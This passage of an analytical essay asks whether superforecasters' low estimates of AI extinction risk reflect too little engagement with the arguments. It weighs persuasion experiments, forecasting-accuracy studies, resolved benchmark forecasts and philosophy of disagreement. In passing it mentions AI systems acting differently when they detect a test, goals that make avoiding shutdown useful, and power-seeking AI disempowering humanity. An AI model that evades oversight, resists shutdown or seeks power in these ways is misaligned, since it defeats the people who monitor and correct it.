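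A more serious problem is that Kestin and Soares asked about prior familiarity only after the event. Someone who had just heard several striking new arguments might conclude that she had known only "a little" before, while someone who heard nothing surprising might say she had known "a great deal". Changes in opinion could therefore affect reported familiarity, as well as familiarity affecting changes in opinion. Asking the question at the start would have prevented this.

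The event also had only one speaker, who co-wrote the study, and no comparison audience heard an equally able skeptic. Attendees may have felt some pressure to agree with him, although their answers were anonymous. Nobody asked them again a month later, so the effect could have faded within days.

The survey also couldn't have detected most of the changes that matter for superforecasters, because its lowest band covered everything under 5%. A superforecaster who went from the superforecasters' 0.38% in the XPT to the AI experts' 3% after hearing Soares's talk would have raised their estimate about eightfold and stayed in the same band.

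### Short readings and long discussions

Field's survey included a small experiment that avoids some of these problems. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements about AI, read one of four short passages assigned at random, and then rated the statements again. One passage was by Stuart Russell, the co-author of a leading AI textbook. Another was an older essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy on the dangers of new technology, and a third was a vivid account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The fourth, used as a baseline, was a news article about AI that didn't mention existential risk.

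Concern rose slightly after the reading, but Field could not show that the passages had any effect. The alarming passages and the news article produced similar changes. Random assignment makes this a better test than the Harvard event, because the people who read about AI risk hadn't chosen to do so. But only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, or about 22 for each passage, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect. The reading also took less than five minutes, so critics who think the arguments take weeks to understand would not expect it to change much.

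The XPT gave participants far more time, but Karger and colleagues found that four months of discussion did not materially change either group's estimates. McCluskey's impression that the superforecasters moved further from the experts is consistent with this finding if the change was small.

Critics would expect more engagement to raise the superforecasters' estimates, but the estimates drifted down. Learning may not have caused the drift, since the superforecasters could have reassured one another in the first round of group discussion, before they met the experts. Or they may have learned something, such as how many conditions an AI system would have to meet before it could kill everyone.

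The lack of movement is evidence against the idea that superforecasters gave low estimates only because nobody had told them why specialists were worried. It doesn't show that the arguments fail to persuade superforecasters who understand them, because some of the discussion was thin.

### Superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report

The superforecasters in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* had to engage with a single detailed argument. Good Judgment recruited 21 of them to review Joe Carlsmith's report and estimate the probability of each of its six premises, and most let Good Judgment publish their reviews. To account for objections like Lifland's, the survey also included a question about whether multiplying the premises' probabilities gave a different result from estimating the risk directly.

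Good Judgment classed 10 of the reviewers as experts in AI and 11 as non-experts. Both groups were superforecasters reviewing the same report, so comparing them comes close to isolating the effect of technical knowledge. The table shows medians calculated from the individual answers Carlsmith published. The estimate for each premise assumes that the earlier premises are true, and all the estimates are for 2070.

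| Premise or outcome | AI experts (10) | Non-experts (11) |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems that can plan and act strategically become feasible | 75% | 60% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 90% | 82% |
| Aligning them is much harder than building misaligned but attractive ones | 65% | 40% |
| Some seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 14% | 40% |
| This disempowers almost all of humanity | 14% | 10% |
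| Disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 20% | 95% |
| All of these happen | 0.15% | 0.2–0.4% |

The experts thought alignment was harder than the non-experts did, as critics would predict if technical knowledge helps people see the problem. But they thought misaligned systems were much less likely to do a trillion dollars of damage, and their median estimate of the overall risk was slightly lower. The non-experts' overall median is a range because three of them didn't give a single number.

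The experts also disagreed with one another, despite their knowledge of AI. Three of the ten put the overall risk at 5% or more, at least as high as Carlsmith's own estimate when he wrote the report, and another three put it below 0.00001%. With groups this small, the differences between the medians could easily be due to chance, particularly in the overall estimates. The large gap on the final premise has little to do with technical knowledge, since Carlsmith considers that premise mostly a question of ethics.

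This comparison can't settle how more exposure to the arguments would affect people, because technical expertise isn't the same as long study of alignment. It does suggest that superforecasters' low estimates don't usually come from ignorance of how AI works. Selection effects give no clear reason to expect higher or lower estimates from these experts, because they became superforecasters by forecasting other questions and many presumably learned about AI for reasons unrelated to its risks.

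Good Judgment recorded a median estimate of 0.3% for the overall risk in September 2022, after the reviewers had worked alone. The reviewers then discussed the questions as a team on an online platform, and other superforecasters joined them. Everyone had a chance to update in May 2023, and the final median was 1%.

Discussion is only one possible cause of this change, although it looks like the effect critics expect from fuller engagement. The newcomers to the group may have been more worried than the original reviewers. OpenAI also released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the two dates, which changed many people's expectations about AI.

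Taken together, the answers about individual premises moved in the other direction. The group became more confident in the first three premises and less confident in the last three, and its estimate for disempowerment fell from 13.5% to 5%. Multiplying the September medians gives an overall risk of about 0.9%, while Carlsmith calculates that the May medians give about 0.2%. The risk implied by the superforecasters' premises therefore fell by about three-quarters, while their direct estimate more than tripled. Multiplying medians is crude, but given this discrepancy, the direct estimate alone is poor evidence that discussion made them more worried about Carlsmith's argument.

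The answers to an additional question support the critics more. Superforecasters who had reviewed a long argument for AI risk gave a 6% chance that, if artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070, losing control of it would lead to extinction or drastically limit humanity's future by 2200. In the survey after the XPT, its superforecasters gave a 3% chance of extinction by 2200 under a similar assumption, and its experts gave 7%. The 6% is closer to the experts' estimate, but it includes futures in which people survive and permanently lose control, so it should be higher than 3% even if reviewing the argument had no effect.

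Carlsmith wrote that the arguments in the superforecasters' reviews hadn't moved him much, though he had become somewhat more skeptical of his own view because they gave lower numbers after engaging in some depth. He had spent far longer on the question than they had, and each side stayed near its original position after studying the other's case. His reaction could be due to deep knowledge or to attachment to a conclusion he had already defended in public.

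### Who moves, and in which direction

Engaging with the arguments doesn't move everyone's estimates in the same direction. Estimates rose most clearly among people who were new to the subject and heard the case from a committed advocate. The rise was large, and selection can't explain it, but newcomers who heard an equally good skeptic might have lowered their estimates just as much. Until someone runs that comparison, the Harvard results are better evidence of how much a good talk can persuade people than of what they would believe after careful study.

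People who already know the field usually change their views little. In the Harvard audience, three-quarters of those who knew "a great deal" chose the same band again, and Field's AI researchers barely reacted to the passages he gave them. This makes sense if they had already taken the arguments into account, but people who have stopped listening would also change little.

Superforecasters have not moved consistently in either direction. In the XPT they seem to have become slightly less worried, while the direct estimates of Good Judgment's group rose. The skeptics in the 2023 collaboration barely moved. None of these groups came close to the estimates of the people most worried about AI, although a few individuals did.

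This weakens the claim that fuller engagement would have raised the superforecasters' estimates. Critics can still argue that a small shift would matter, since going from 0.38% to 1% would nearly triple the estimated risk and none of these studies could reliably detect a change of that size. But they can't assume that superforecasters would react as the newcomers at Harvard did. They also can't assume that the same reading would raise superforecasters' estimates to those of well-read AI researchers, since selection may explain why the researchers' estimates are higher.

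## Does more study make forecasts more accurate?

People who put more work into their forecasts tend to be more accurate on questions that resolve within months, where they can follow the news and see their scores. When they get no feedback, extra information can make them more confident without making them more accurate. Experts' 2022 forecasts of technical progress in AI have proved more accurate than superforecasters', though both groups underestimated it. That supports the critics, but forecasting AI capabilities is a different task from forecasting whether AI will kill everyone.

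### Effort on questions with quick answers

Barbara Mellers, Tetlock and their colleagues measured effort among 743 volunteers who made forecasts for the Good Judgment Project in both of its first two years. They recorded how often each person revised a forecast, how many questions they attempted and, in the second year, how long they looked at a question before answering. They also tested the volunteers' reasoning and knowledge of politics. The table shows how closely each measure tracked accuracy, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

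| Measure | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| How often the person revised forecasts | 0.49 |
| Time spent on a question before forecasting | 0.30 |
| Working in a team | 0.30 |
| Intelligence | 0.22 |
| Political knowledge | 0.22 |
| Training in probability | 0.17 |
| Number of questions attempted | −0.07 |

Time spent before forecasting accounts for about 9% of the variation in accuracy, and frequency of revision for about 24%. Part of the 9% reflects teamwork. People randomly assigned to teams spent longer on questions and forecast more accurately, partly because they shared news and criticized one another's reasoning. After controlling for teams, intelligence and the other measures, a person who spent one standard deviation more time than average was only 0.13 standard deviations more accurate.

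These are measures of effort on the task. The closest measure of prior exposure is political knowledge, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. But everyone in the sample was educated and interested enough to volunteer, so they differed less in political knowledge than a specialist and a newcomer differ in knowledge of AI risk. The 5% may therefore understate the effect of a large difference in knowledge.

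Forecasters who revise their forecasts more often tend to be more accurate. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) analyzed all four years of the tournament, with 515 forecasters and 481 questions that stayed open for a median of 81 days. It measured accuracy with a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 (perfect) to 2, on which always answering 50% scores 0.5. It estimated that an average untrained forecaster would score 0.36, and that one who made 2.8 forecasts per question instead of the typical 1.7 would score 0.33.

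People who revised often made first forecasts that were no better than anyone else's. They were more accurate only in their later forecasts on each question. Someone who checks every week whether Bashar al-Assad is likely to lose power hears about each offensive and each round of talks, and also sees the deadline getting closer. Forecasters get very little of this help on a question about 2100, so an estimate of extinction risk made in 2022 is much more like a first forecast.

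People who revised in smaller steps tended to make more accurate first forecasts. Those whose revisions were one standard deviation smaller than average made first forecasts that were, on average, 0.12 standard deviations more accurate. Atanasov and colleagues think such people could tell that their first answers needed little correction. Superforecasters' revisions averaged 11 percentage points, compared with 20 for the main sample, though superforecasters made more than twice as many forecasts per question.

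This makes it harder to interpret superforecasters who barely changed their forecasts after hearing the case for AI risk. Small revisions were a sign of skill in this tournament, but forecasters who often re-entered the same number were slightly less accurate than those who seldom did, with estimated scores of 0.37 and 0.35, where lower is better. An unchanged forecast can come from a good first answer or from a failure to reconsider a bad one.

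The best causal evidence is about training in forecasting rather than study of a subject. Mellers et al. (2014) randomly assigned forecasters to conditions to test whether training and teamwork improved accuracy. The training took about an hour and covered how to find comparable past cases, combine conflicting sources and revise forecasts as news came in. According to Atanasov and colleagues, the training improved accuracy by about 8–10% in each of four years. The researchers also report in Scientific American that the people they trained later revised their forecasts more often and in smaller steps.

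An hour of forecasting training therefore helped people forecast on subjects they hadn't specially studied. But nobody randomly assigned forecasters to spend longer on their questions, so effort and accuracy may be linked partly because better forecasters chose to work harder. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that more able and knowledgeable people may have worked harder because they enjoyed the task more.

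Practice may also have helped. Scores on a test of pattern recognition correlated at 0.22 with accuracy on the first 50 questions, but only at 0.10 on the last 50. One explanation is that two years of answering questions and seeing how their answers scored helped people who began with weaker reasoning skills partly catch up.

### When more information only adds confidence

In *Overconfidence in Case-Study Judgments* (1965), Stuart Oskamp gave 32 people the life story of a young man in four installments. Eight were working clinical psychologists and the rest were psychology students. After each installment, all 32 answered the same 25 multiple-choice questions about his behavior and attitudes, and said how likely each of their answers was to be right. Guessing would have got 20% right. They got 26% right after the first installment and 28% after the last, while their average confidence rose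 from 33% to 53%.

Paul Slovic (1973) reported something similar for eight experienced horse-race handicappers, who estimate horses' chances of winning. Each picked the facts he considered most useful from a list of 88, then predicted the results of past races using 5, 10, 20 and finally 40 of them. They were about as accurate with 5 facts as with 40, but much more confident with 40.

These studies are small and old, and each has a limitation that matters here. Oskamp's judges did little better than guessing even with the whole file, so the file may not have contained the answers, in which case reading more of it couldn't have helped much. The two sides disagree about whether the literature on alignment is like that file.

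Slovic's handicappers already knew from years of watching races which five facts to ask for. That supports the superforecasters' defenders' view that a skilled judge can do well after a fairly short look. But a superforecaster who is new to alignment may not know which five arguments matter most, and her general skill won't make up for picking the wrong ones.

Someone who becomes overconfident about AI risk could settle on 0.01% as easily as on 90%. Oskamp's result is therefore a reason to suspect overconfidence in anyone who has studied the subject for a long time, including skeptics who have spent years arguing that the danger is exaggerated.

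### Specialists with one big theory

In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock reported on forecasts he had collected from political professionals since the 1980s. He asked them, for example, whether apartheid in South Africa would end without violence and whether a coup would remove Mikhail Gorbachev. The experts often struggled to beat simple statistical rules.

Tetlock borrowed the labels "hedgehog" and "fox" from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs explain as much as possible with one big idea, while foxes combine many smaller ideas and change them from case to case. The hedgehogs were less accurate and more overconfident, and they did especially badly on long-range forecasts in their own specialties. Tetlock argued that knowing more gave them more material to defend their theory.

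Tetlock's result is the most direct evidence for the claim that long study can make forecasts worse. Someone who believes that any sufficiently capable AI system will seek power, and who fits each new event to that belief, has the habits of a hedgehog. So does someone who answers every question about AI by saying that the world changes slowly. The result is about how people use what they know, and specialists in AI risk could be foxes.

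The difference also looks smaller in later data. In the Good Judgment Project, Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues asked forecasters to rate themselves on a scale from fox to hedgehog. Those who called themselves hedgehogs were slightly less accurate, but the correlation was only 0.09, which the researchers didn't count as statistically significant. But a single self-rating is a much cruder measure than the questionnaire Tetlock used for his book, and true hedgehogs may rarely volunteer for a tournament that scores them in public.

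### Whether the same evidence drives people apart

If people interpret evidence to suit themselves, more reading could harden whatever view they started with. Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper tested this in *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (1979). They recruited 48 students, half who supported the death penalty and half who opposed it. Everyone read about two studies, one suggesting that executions deter murder and one suggesting that they don't. The students thought the study that agreed with them was better done. After reading both, they said they had become more convinced of their original position.

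Researchers have repeatedly found that people judge evidence less harshly when it supports their views, but there is weaker support for the claim that mixed evidence drives people's views further apart. Lord, Ross and Lepper relied on students' own reports of how their attitudes had changed. When Arthur Miller and colleagues (1993) instead compared attitudes measured before and after the reading, they found little sign of polarization.

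*Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock, 2020) reports three large experiments, including one on the death penalty, that randomly assigned the evidence people saw. On average, people's views moved slightly towards the evidence, whether or not they had agreed with it at the start.

The results of FRI's 2023 collaboration are closer to those of this later work than to those of the original study. Neither group became more extreme after eight weeks of shared arguments, so polarization is a poor explanation for specialists' high estimates. Selection and reinforcement from like-minded colleagues could still contribute, since neither depends on polarization.

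### What feedback changes

The studies in which effort helped gave people more feedback than the ones in which it didn't. In the Good Judgment Project, forecasters attempted an average of 121 of the 199 questions over two years, and could see their score change each time a question closed. Oskamp's judges never learned which of their answers were right. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues cite an argument by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein that people develop a skill only if the environment is regular enough to learn from and they get the chance to practice. Forecasting extinction doesn't meet those conditions, whereas forecasting elections more or less does.

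Suppose two people each spend 200 hours on AI risk. One makes a hundred forecasts of what new AI systems will do and finds that they reach milestones an average of two years earlier than she expected. She can correct for that in her next forecasts. The other spends the time improving his answers to objections. He may find a real mistake in his reasoning, which would improve his estimate. But if he is only getting better at defending a mistaken view, he will see no results that reveal the mistake, and the work will still feel like progress.

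People can learn without feedback from events. Mathematicians, for example, find mistakes in proofs by checking each other's steps. People can check some steps in arguments about AI risk this way, such as whether a given goal makes it useful to avoid being switched off, but nobody can yet check others, such as whether a power-seeking AI system could take power from every government.

Alignment specialists also get some feedback from experiments. A researcher who predicts that a new model will behave differently when it detects a test can find out within weeks whether she was right. If she has made many such predictions and most came true, that is a reason to trust her about how AI systems behave, but a much weaker reason to trust her about whether they could cause extinction. Hours of exposure are a poor measure of this kind of learning, because two people with the same hours may have tested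 their beliefs very different numbers of times.

Results can also bring forecasters' estimates closer together where arguments have failed to. A group called Active Site ran a randomized trial of whether access to large language models helps novices do molecular biology in a laboratory. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes forecasts of the trial by superforecasters and experts. After the forecasters learned the results and saw one another's forecasts, their estimates of biological risk spanned a notably narrower range. XPT participants could also see one another's forecasts but hardly converged, so the trial's results probably caused part of the narrowing.

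### Four AI benchmarks and a climate comparison

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's questions had resolved, including some about AI. These provide the first direct test of whether the group with more prior exposure forecast AI more accurately.

Three of the questions were about how well language models would score on the standard tests MATH (competition math problems), MMLU (dozens of academic subjects) and QuALITY (comprehension of long texts). Another was about when an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best high-school students. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group assigned in 2022 to what happened.

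| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The median superforecaster had expected this in 2035, ten years too late, and the median domain expert in 2030, five years too late.

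The experts gave a higher probability to all four outcomes. If the outcomes were independent, they would favor the experts' forecasts over the superforecasters' by about 65 to 1, the product of the four ratios in the table. They clearly aren't independent, because they all resulted from rapid progress in language models. If they count as only one typical result, they favor the experts by about 3 to 1. The right ratio is probably between these two, so the experts' advantage on AI progress looks real, but its size is uncertain.

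Across all 38 questions, though, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. The experts must therefore have been less accurate than superforecasters on some other questions, such as those about climate.

Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 320,000 and the experts 600,000. On both questions, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, as they also did on AI, and their forecasts were less accurate.

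This pattern has two possible explanations. AI experts may have known things about language models that the superforecasters didn't, while climate experts were unlucky. Or experts may tend to be optimistic about how fast technology will advance, perhaps because optimists are more likely to go into technical fields. That optimism would have made their forecasts more accurate for AI between 2022 and 2025, but less accurate for climate technology. We can't tell from the resolved questions which explanation is right, but only the first gives a reason to think that the AI experts' exposure made them more accurate.

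Other comparisons in the review show that some kind of skill or knowledge mattered. Superforecasters and experts were both far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly the difference between the middle of a group and its bottom 3%. But individual participants did not beat two mechanical rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the existing trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, far more than the difference between superforecasters and experts.

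Forecasters have been more accurate over shorter horizons. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median forecasts in one survey with the actual 2025 results. Forecasters expected a top score of 40% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and the result was 40.7%. Their forecasts were 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skills, and also too low on a test of computer use. Forecasters with a short horizon can start from recent results, which people forecasting 2025 in 2022 did not have.

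### Why the groups' scores don't isolate effort

Even if the experts in the XPT clearly outperformed the superforecasters on AI questions, that wouldn't show that more effort produces better forecasts. The experts had more prior exposure but were much more likely to drop out. If they forecast AI benchmarks better, the most likely reason is something they brought to the tournament rather than their effort during it.

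FRI's later work again shows that effort and exposure don't always go together. For *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 339 experts from universities, AI companies and policy organizations, and surveyed them monthly alongside superforecasters and members of the public. The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey. They wrote more than 100 words to explain a forecast 25% of the time, compared with 47% for superforecasters, who were also about three times as likely to write more than 200 words.

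Length is a rough measure of effort, and an expert may need fewer words to explain something she knows well. Still, these figures are no evidence that superforecasters answer questions about AI carelessly. If they are at a disadvantage, it is more likely because they know less about the subject.

Technical knowledge doesn't seem to make much difference to forecasts within the panel either. Murphy and colleagues found few significant differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, people in industry and people in policy. A labor economist has presumably read much less about how AI systems work than a computer scientist has, but their forecasts are similar. This may be because the relevant facts are now widely known, or because all these experts are relying on the same public discussion.

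A better comparison would hold the type of person constant. FRI could compare superforecasters who had read a lot about AI before the XPT with those who hadn't, and see which group did better on the benchmarks. But only about 10 of the superforecasters had done much recent work on existential risk, and that work may not have involved AI. A more reliable test would be an experiment in which researchers randomly assign some forecasters to spend 40 hours reading about AI and others to spend the same time making and scoring short-range forecasts, then ask both groups to forecast events in the following year.

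### Short-range accuracy and long-range risk

Past accuracy is usually a good way to decide whom to believe. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* found that psychological traits help predict who will forecast well when people have answered few questions, but that past performance is a better predictor once enough questions have resolved. If past accuracy were also a good guide on extinction, FRI could look at how the XPT's most accurate participants estimated the risk.

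When the Forecasting Research Institute reviewed the 38 questions, it divided participants into four groups by accuracy and compared their estimates of the various risks by 2100. The correlations between short-range accuracy and long-range risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The institute concluded that short-range accuracy is so far only limited evidence about whose long-range risk estimates are most credible.

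Participants who did well at reciprocal scoring tended to give lower estimates of risk, but those who proved good at predicting events did not. Skill at predicting what other people will say may therefore be a poor substitute for skill at predicting what will happen, at least for this purpose.

The absence of a correlation in these data doesn't rule out a weak one. With at most 169 people, a true correlation of about 0.15 could easily go unnoticed. Thirty-eight questions also give a noisy measure of someone's skill, especially when several of them depend on the same trend, and noise makes any real relationship look weaker. A strong relationship would probably have shown up anyway. The data support neither the claim that the best forecasters have recognized flaws in the case for AI risk nor the claim that the best forecasters are the worried ones.

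The next XPT questions resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on advanced AI, will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. The experts' forecast will look much better if he does, but the result will barely distinguish the two groups if he doesn't, since both thought it unlikely.

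### Similar dates for general AI

By 2025, experts' and superforecasters' expectations about AI had become very similar. In the first three surveys of FRI's panel, Murphy and colleagues found that the two groups mostly agreed, and that superforecasters expected slightly less progress where they differed. The public expected noticeably less progress than the experts on most questions.

The panel returned to the subject in spring 2026. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The institute counts AI as AGI only if it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming AGI arrives by 2100, the experts' median date is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047.

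These aren't the same experts who took part in the XPT, and they answered a different question, so the change since 2022 may partly reflect those differences. But the change would also make sense if forecasters learn from feedback. Between the two studies, AI systems publicly passed one test after another, and superforecasters could see that their earlier forecasts had been too low. They could have corrected for this without reading anything new about alignment.

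Agreement between the two groups on the panel doesn't make their forecasts right, because both could again be expecting too little AI progress. Even the domain experts underestimated progress on the four XPT benchmarks, giving the outcomes that occurred an average probability of only 24.6%.

The matching dates also narrow down the possible reasons for the disagreement about extinction. In 2022, superforecasters put the risk low partly because they didn't expect powerful AI for a very long time. That explanation is hard to defend now that their median date for AGI is three years earlier than the experts'. If they still give much lower estimates of extinction than specialists do, it must be mainly because of what they think will happen after AGI arrives.

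### From capability to extinction

An estimate of extinction risk combines a forecast of when powerful AI will arrive with a judgment about what it will do. The benchmarks test only the forecast. A superforecaster who had been much too doubtful about AI progress could fully correct that mistake and still give a low estimate of extinction. In the survey after the XPT, the median superforecaster gave a low estimate even when assuming that AGI arrives by 2070.

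XPT participants' answers suggest that predicting near-term developments in AI and judging its risks are separate tasks. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, participants agreed considerably more about the developments than about the risks. AI experts tended to expect certain capabilities somewhat sooner than the other participants did, but this difference was modest compared with the eightfold gap in their forecasts of extinction.

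The two kinds of forecast also call for different knowledge. A forecaster can better predict a score on a mathematics test by knowing how quickly scores have been rising and whether developers are about to spend more on computing power. A forecaster predicting extinction has to judge whether developers would notice a dangerous system, how governments would respond, and whether anyone could survive in remote places. AI experts probably know more than superforecasters about whether developers would notice a dangerous system, but a record of accurate forecasts about wars and political crises may be more useful than a record in AI for judging how governments would respond.

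However, the superforecasters' mistakes about AI progress may also be relevant to their judgment of the danger. If AI systems improve much faster than people expect, governments and safety researchers have less time to prepare, so AGI in 2030 could be more dangerous than AGI in 2065. The survey question covered both possibilities because it set only a latest date. A superforecaster who pictured AGI arriving late might give a higher estimate today.

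The mistakes also matter because superforecasters rely heavily on past rates of change, which made their AI forecasts too low in all four cases. If they estimated the chance of extinction in the same way, that estimate could be too low as well. But relying on past rates works well on most questions, including those about climate technology, where experts made larger errors because they expected rapid change. Four benchmarks that rose together show that past trends were a bad guide to AI progress between 2022 and 2025, but we can't infer from them how often a new technology that surprises forecasters goes on to cause a catastrophe.

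## How large a discount the asymmetry can justify

An outsider who discounts the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% can move at most to the experts' 3%, and a moderate discount gives an estimate between 1% and 2%. A discount can be fair if the superforecasters spent less time on the question. It usually isn't fair to discount their estimate on the grounds that they would agree with the experts if they understood the arguments, because that assumes the experts are right.

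### Reasons that don't assume the answer

In *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism* (2011), the philosopher David Christensen defends a rule he calls Independence. Under this rule, when someone disagrees with me, I should judge how far to trust her opinion without relying on the reasoning that led me to mine. Otherwise even an amateur could dismiss a whole profession by saying that his view is true, so the experts must be wrong.

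Christensen illustrates the rule with two friends who have equally good records of splitting restaurant bills in their heads. One gets $43 and the other $45. The first should become much less confident in $43, and he can't restore his confidence by pointing out that $45 is wrong. In another version, he has worked the sum out on paper and checked it several times with a calculator. He may then stay confident, because he knows how carefully he worked and can't be as sure that his friend was sincere and paying attention. He could have given this reason before he saw the bill, so it doesn't depend on the answer being $43.

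Discounting for unequal effort seems to pass the same test. In 2021, before the XPT began, a critic could have written down the rule that estimates from people who had studied a risk for years should get more weight than estimates from people who had studied it for weeks. That rule doesn't assume that AI is dangerous. Christensen notes that all sides in the philosophical debate agree that diligence and familiarity with the evidence are relevant.

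The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) lists eight factors that affect how likely someone is to answer a question correctly, including time spent on it, background knowledge and bias. An advantage in one can make up for a deficit in another. A superforecaster's record might offset her lack of exposure to the arguments, and selection effects might offset some of the advantage a specialist gains from years of study.

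A critic who discounts forecasts for lack of effort has to do so whatever the forecasts are. If she wouldn't have called the superforecasters' work shallow had they answered 30% after the same effort, her real objection is to their estimate. She should also discount any AI expert who knew little about alignment or dropped out early.

A reason that satisfies Independence may still justify only a small discount. *Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga 2007) proposes that when you and a friend disagree, your confidence that you are right should equal the probability you would have given, before thinking the question through, to being right if you disagreed under these conditions. For example, if you already believed that your friend would be the mistaken one in 80% of your disagreements in hot weather, because she can't think straight in the heat, you can be 80% confident that she is wrong when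 you disagree on a hot day.

To apply this to AI risk, a critic would need to know how often people who have studied a question less are wrong when they disagree with people who have studied it more. Extra time spent on a question seems to help modestly when the question is short-range. The man in the restaurant had tested his calculator, but nobody has been able to test whether years of studying alignment improve estimates of extinction risk.

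### "They would agree if they understood"

A critic who claims that superforecasters misunderstand the arguments usually has no evidence for this except that they disagree with her. In an example from Elga, two friends judge a long series of horse races by eye and never learn the official results. If one of them assumed in every disagreement that his friend was probably mistaken, he would become convinced that he was the better judge, without any evidence for it. The critic makes the same mistake if she treats a low forecast as a sign of poor understanding and then ignores the forecast because of that poor understanding.

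She could avoid this by testing superforecasters' understanding of the case for AI risk separately from their forecasts. If they couldn't state the case accurately, she would have a fair reason to discount their estimates. The 2023 skeptics' summaries of it were mostly complete, so they give her little reason to do so.

Some philosophers defend an exception for trick questions. If you nearly fell for the trick before noticing it, you have reason to think that many people of your ability fell for it, even though noticing it was part of the disputed reasoning. For example, a critic who once overlooked that a dangerous system could behave well in tests could fairly suspect that many newcomers still overlook it. But a skeptic who was once convinced by the case for AI risk, and later noticed how many conditions it requires, could suspect that the specialists have missed those conditions.

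Philosophers still argue about how to word the rule. *Independence and New Ways to Remain Steadfast in the Face of Disagreement* (2016) presents new counterexamples to Christensen's version and defends a revised one. Brauer, in *Disagreement, the Independence Thesis, and the Value of Repeated Reasoning*, points out that "the reasoning behind your initial belief" could mean either a particular episode of reasoning or a type of reasoning. The distinction could matter for a specialist who has gone over the same argument many times, because her later passes might count as independent checks if the phrase means a single episode, but not if it means a type.

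A worried specialist might reply that the two sides disagree about too many related questions for her to assess the other side neutrally. Elga describes two friends, Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion and about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about so many related questions that she doesn't expect Beth to be right about abortion either, and Elga allows her to give Beth's view less weight. The specialist could say the same of a skeptic who disagrees with her about how fast the world changes and how far to trust theoretical arguments.

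Christensen is less sure about this case, because Ann may still know that Beth is intelligent, honest and familiar with the arguments. The specialist knows more than that about superforecasters, who have a public record on hundreds of questions unrelated to AI. If the specialist may dismiss the skeptic because they disagree about so much, the skeptic may dismiss her for the same reason. An outsider who hasn't taken a side can't use this argument against either of them.

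### Kelly's problem for long-held beliefs

People who discount the specialists often suggest that they have reasoned badly or given in to social pressure. In *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* (2008), Kelly describes how someone's evidence can become lopsided even if she never makes a mistake.

Two people who disagree about whether the death penalty deters murder read the same mixed set of studies. Each examines the studies that contradict his view more closely, so he finds real flaws in them, and he also thinks of more alternative explanations for their results. If a state with the death penalty has fewer murders than its neighbor, the believer credits the death penalty, while the doubter looks for another cause and may find a good one.

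Each of these steps can be reasonable. A flaw in a study is real no matter who finds it or why they looked for it, and evidence supports a claim less strongly once you know of a plausible alternative explanation. But each person ends up knowing many weaknesses in the other side's evidence and few in their own.

Kelly compares this to hearing about a man called Leopold from a single informant, who reports everything bad about him and withholds everything good. You can reasonably think badly of Leopold until you find out that the informant is selective, and then you should adjust your opinion. Someone who knows that people scrutinize evidence unevenly has found out something similar about her own past thinking. Kelly concludes that she should be less confident in her long-held beliefs, unless she has a special reason to think she is an exception.

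Kelly relied on the death penalty experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper, whose finding that mixed evidence polarizes people has held up poorly. His argument depends only on people scrutinizing evidence against their views more closely, but if mixed evidence rarely polarizes them, this uneven scrutiny probably doesn't distort their views very much.

A specialist who became worried about AI ten years ago may have been finding flaws in reassuring arguments ever since. Her objections may all be correct, but she should still wonder how many flaws she would have found in the worrying arguments if she had searched them as hard. A superforecaster who first thought about the subject in 2022 has no such history with AI. He may, however, have spent decades believing that the world changes slowly and that dramatic predictions fail, in which case he will have looked hardest at arguments against those beliefs.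 Kelly's argument applies to both, though probably more to the specialist.

Kelly's argument therefore also applies to whoever uses it. Becoming less confident would lower the estimate of a specialist who thinks the risk is high and raise that of a superforecaster who thinks it is tiny. Kelly doesn't say how far either estimate should move.

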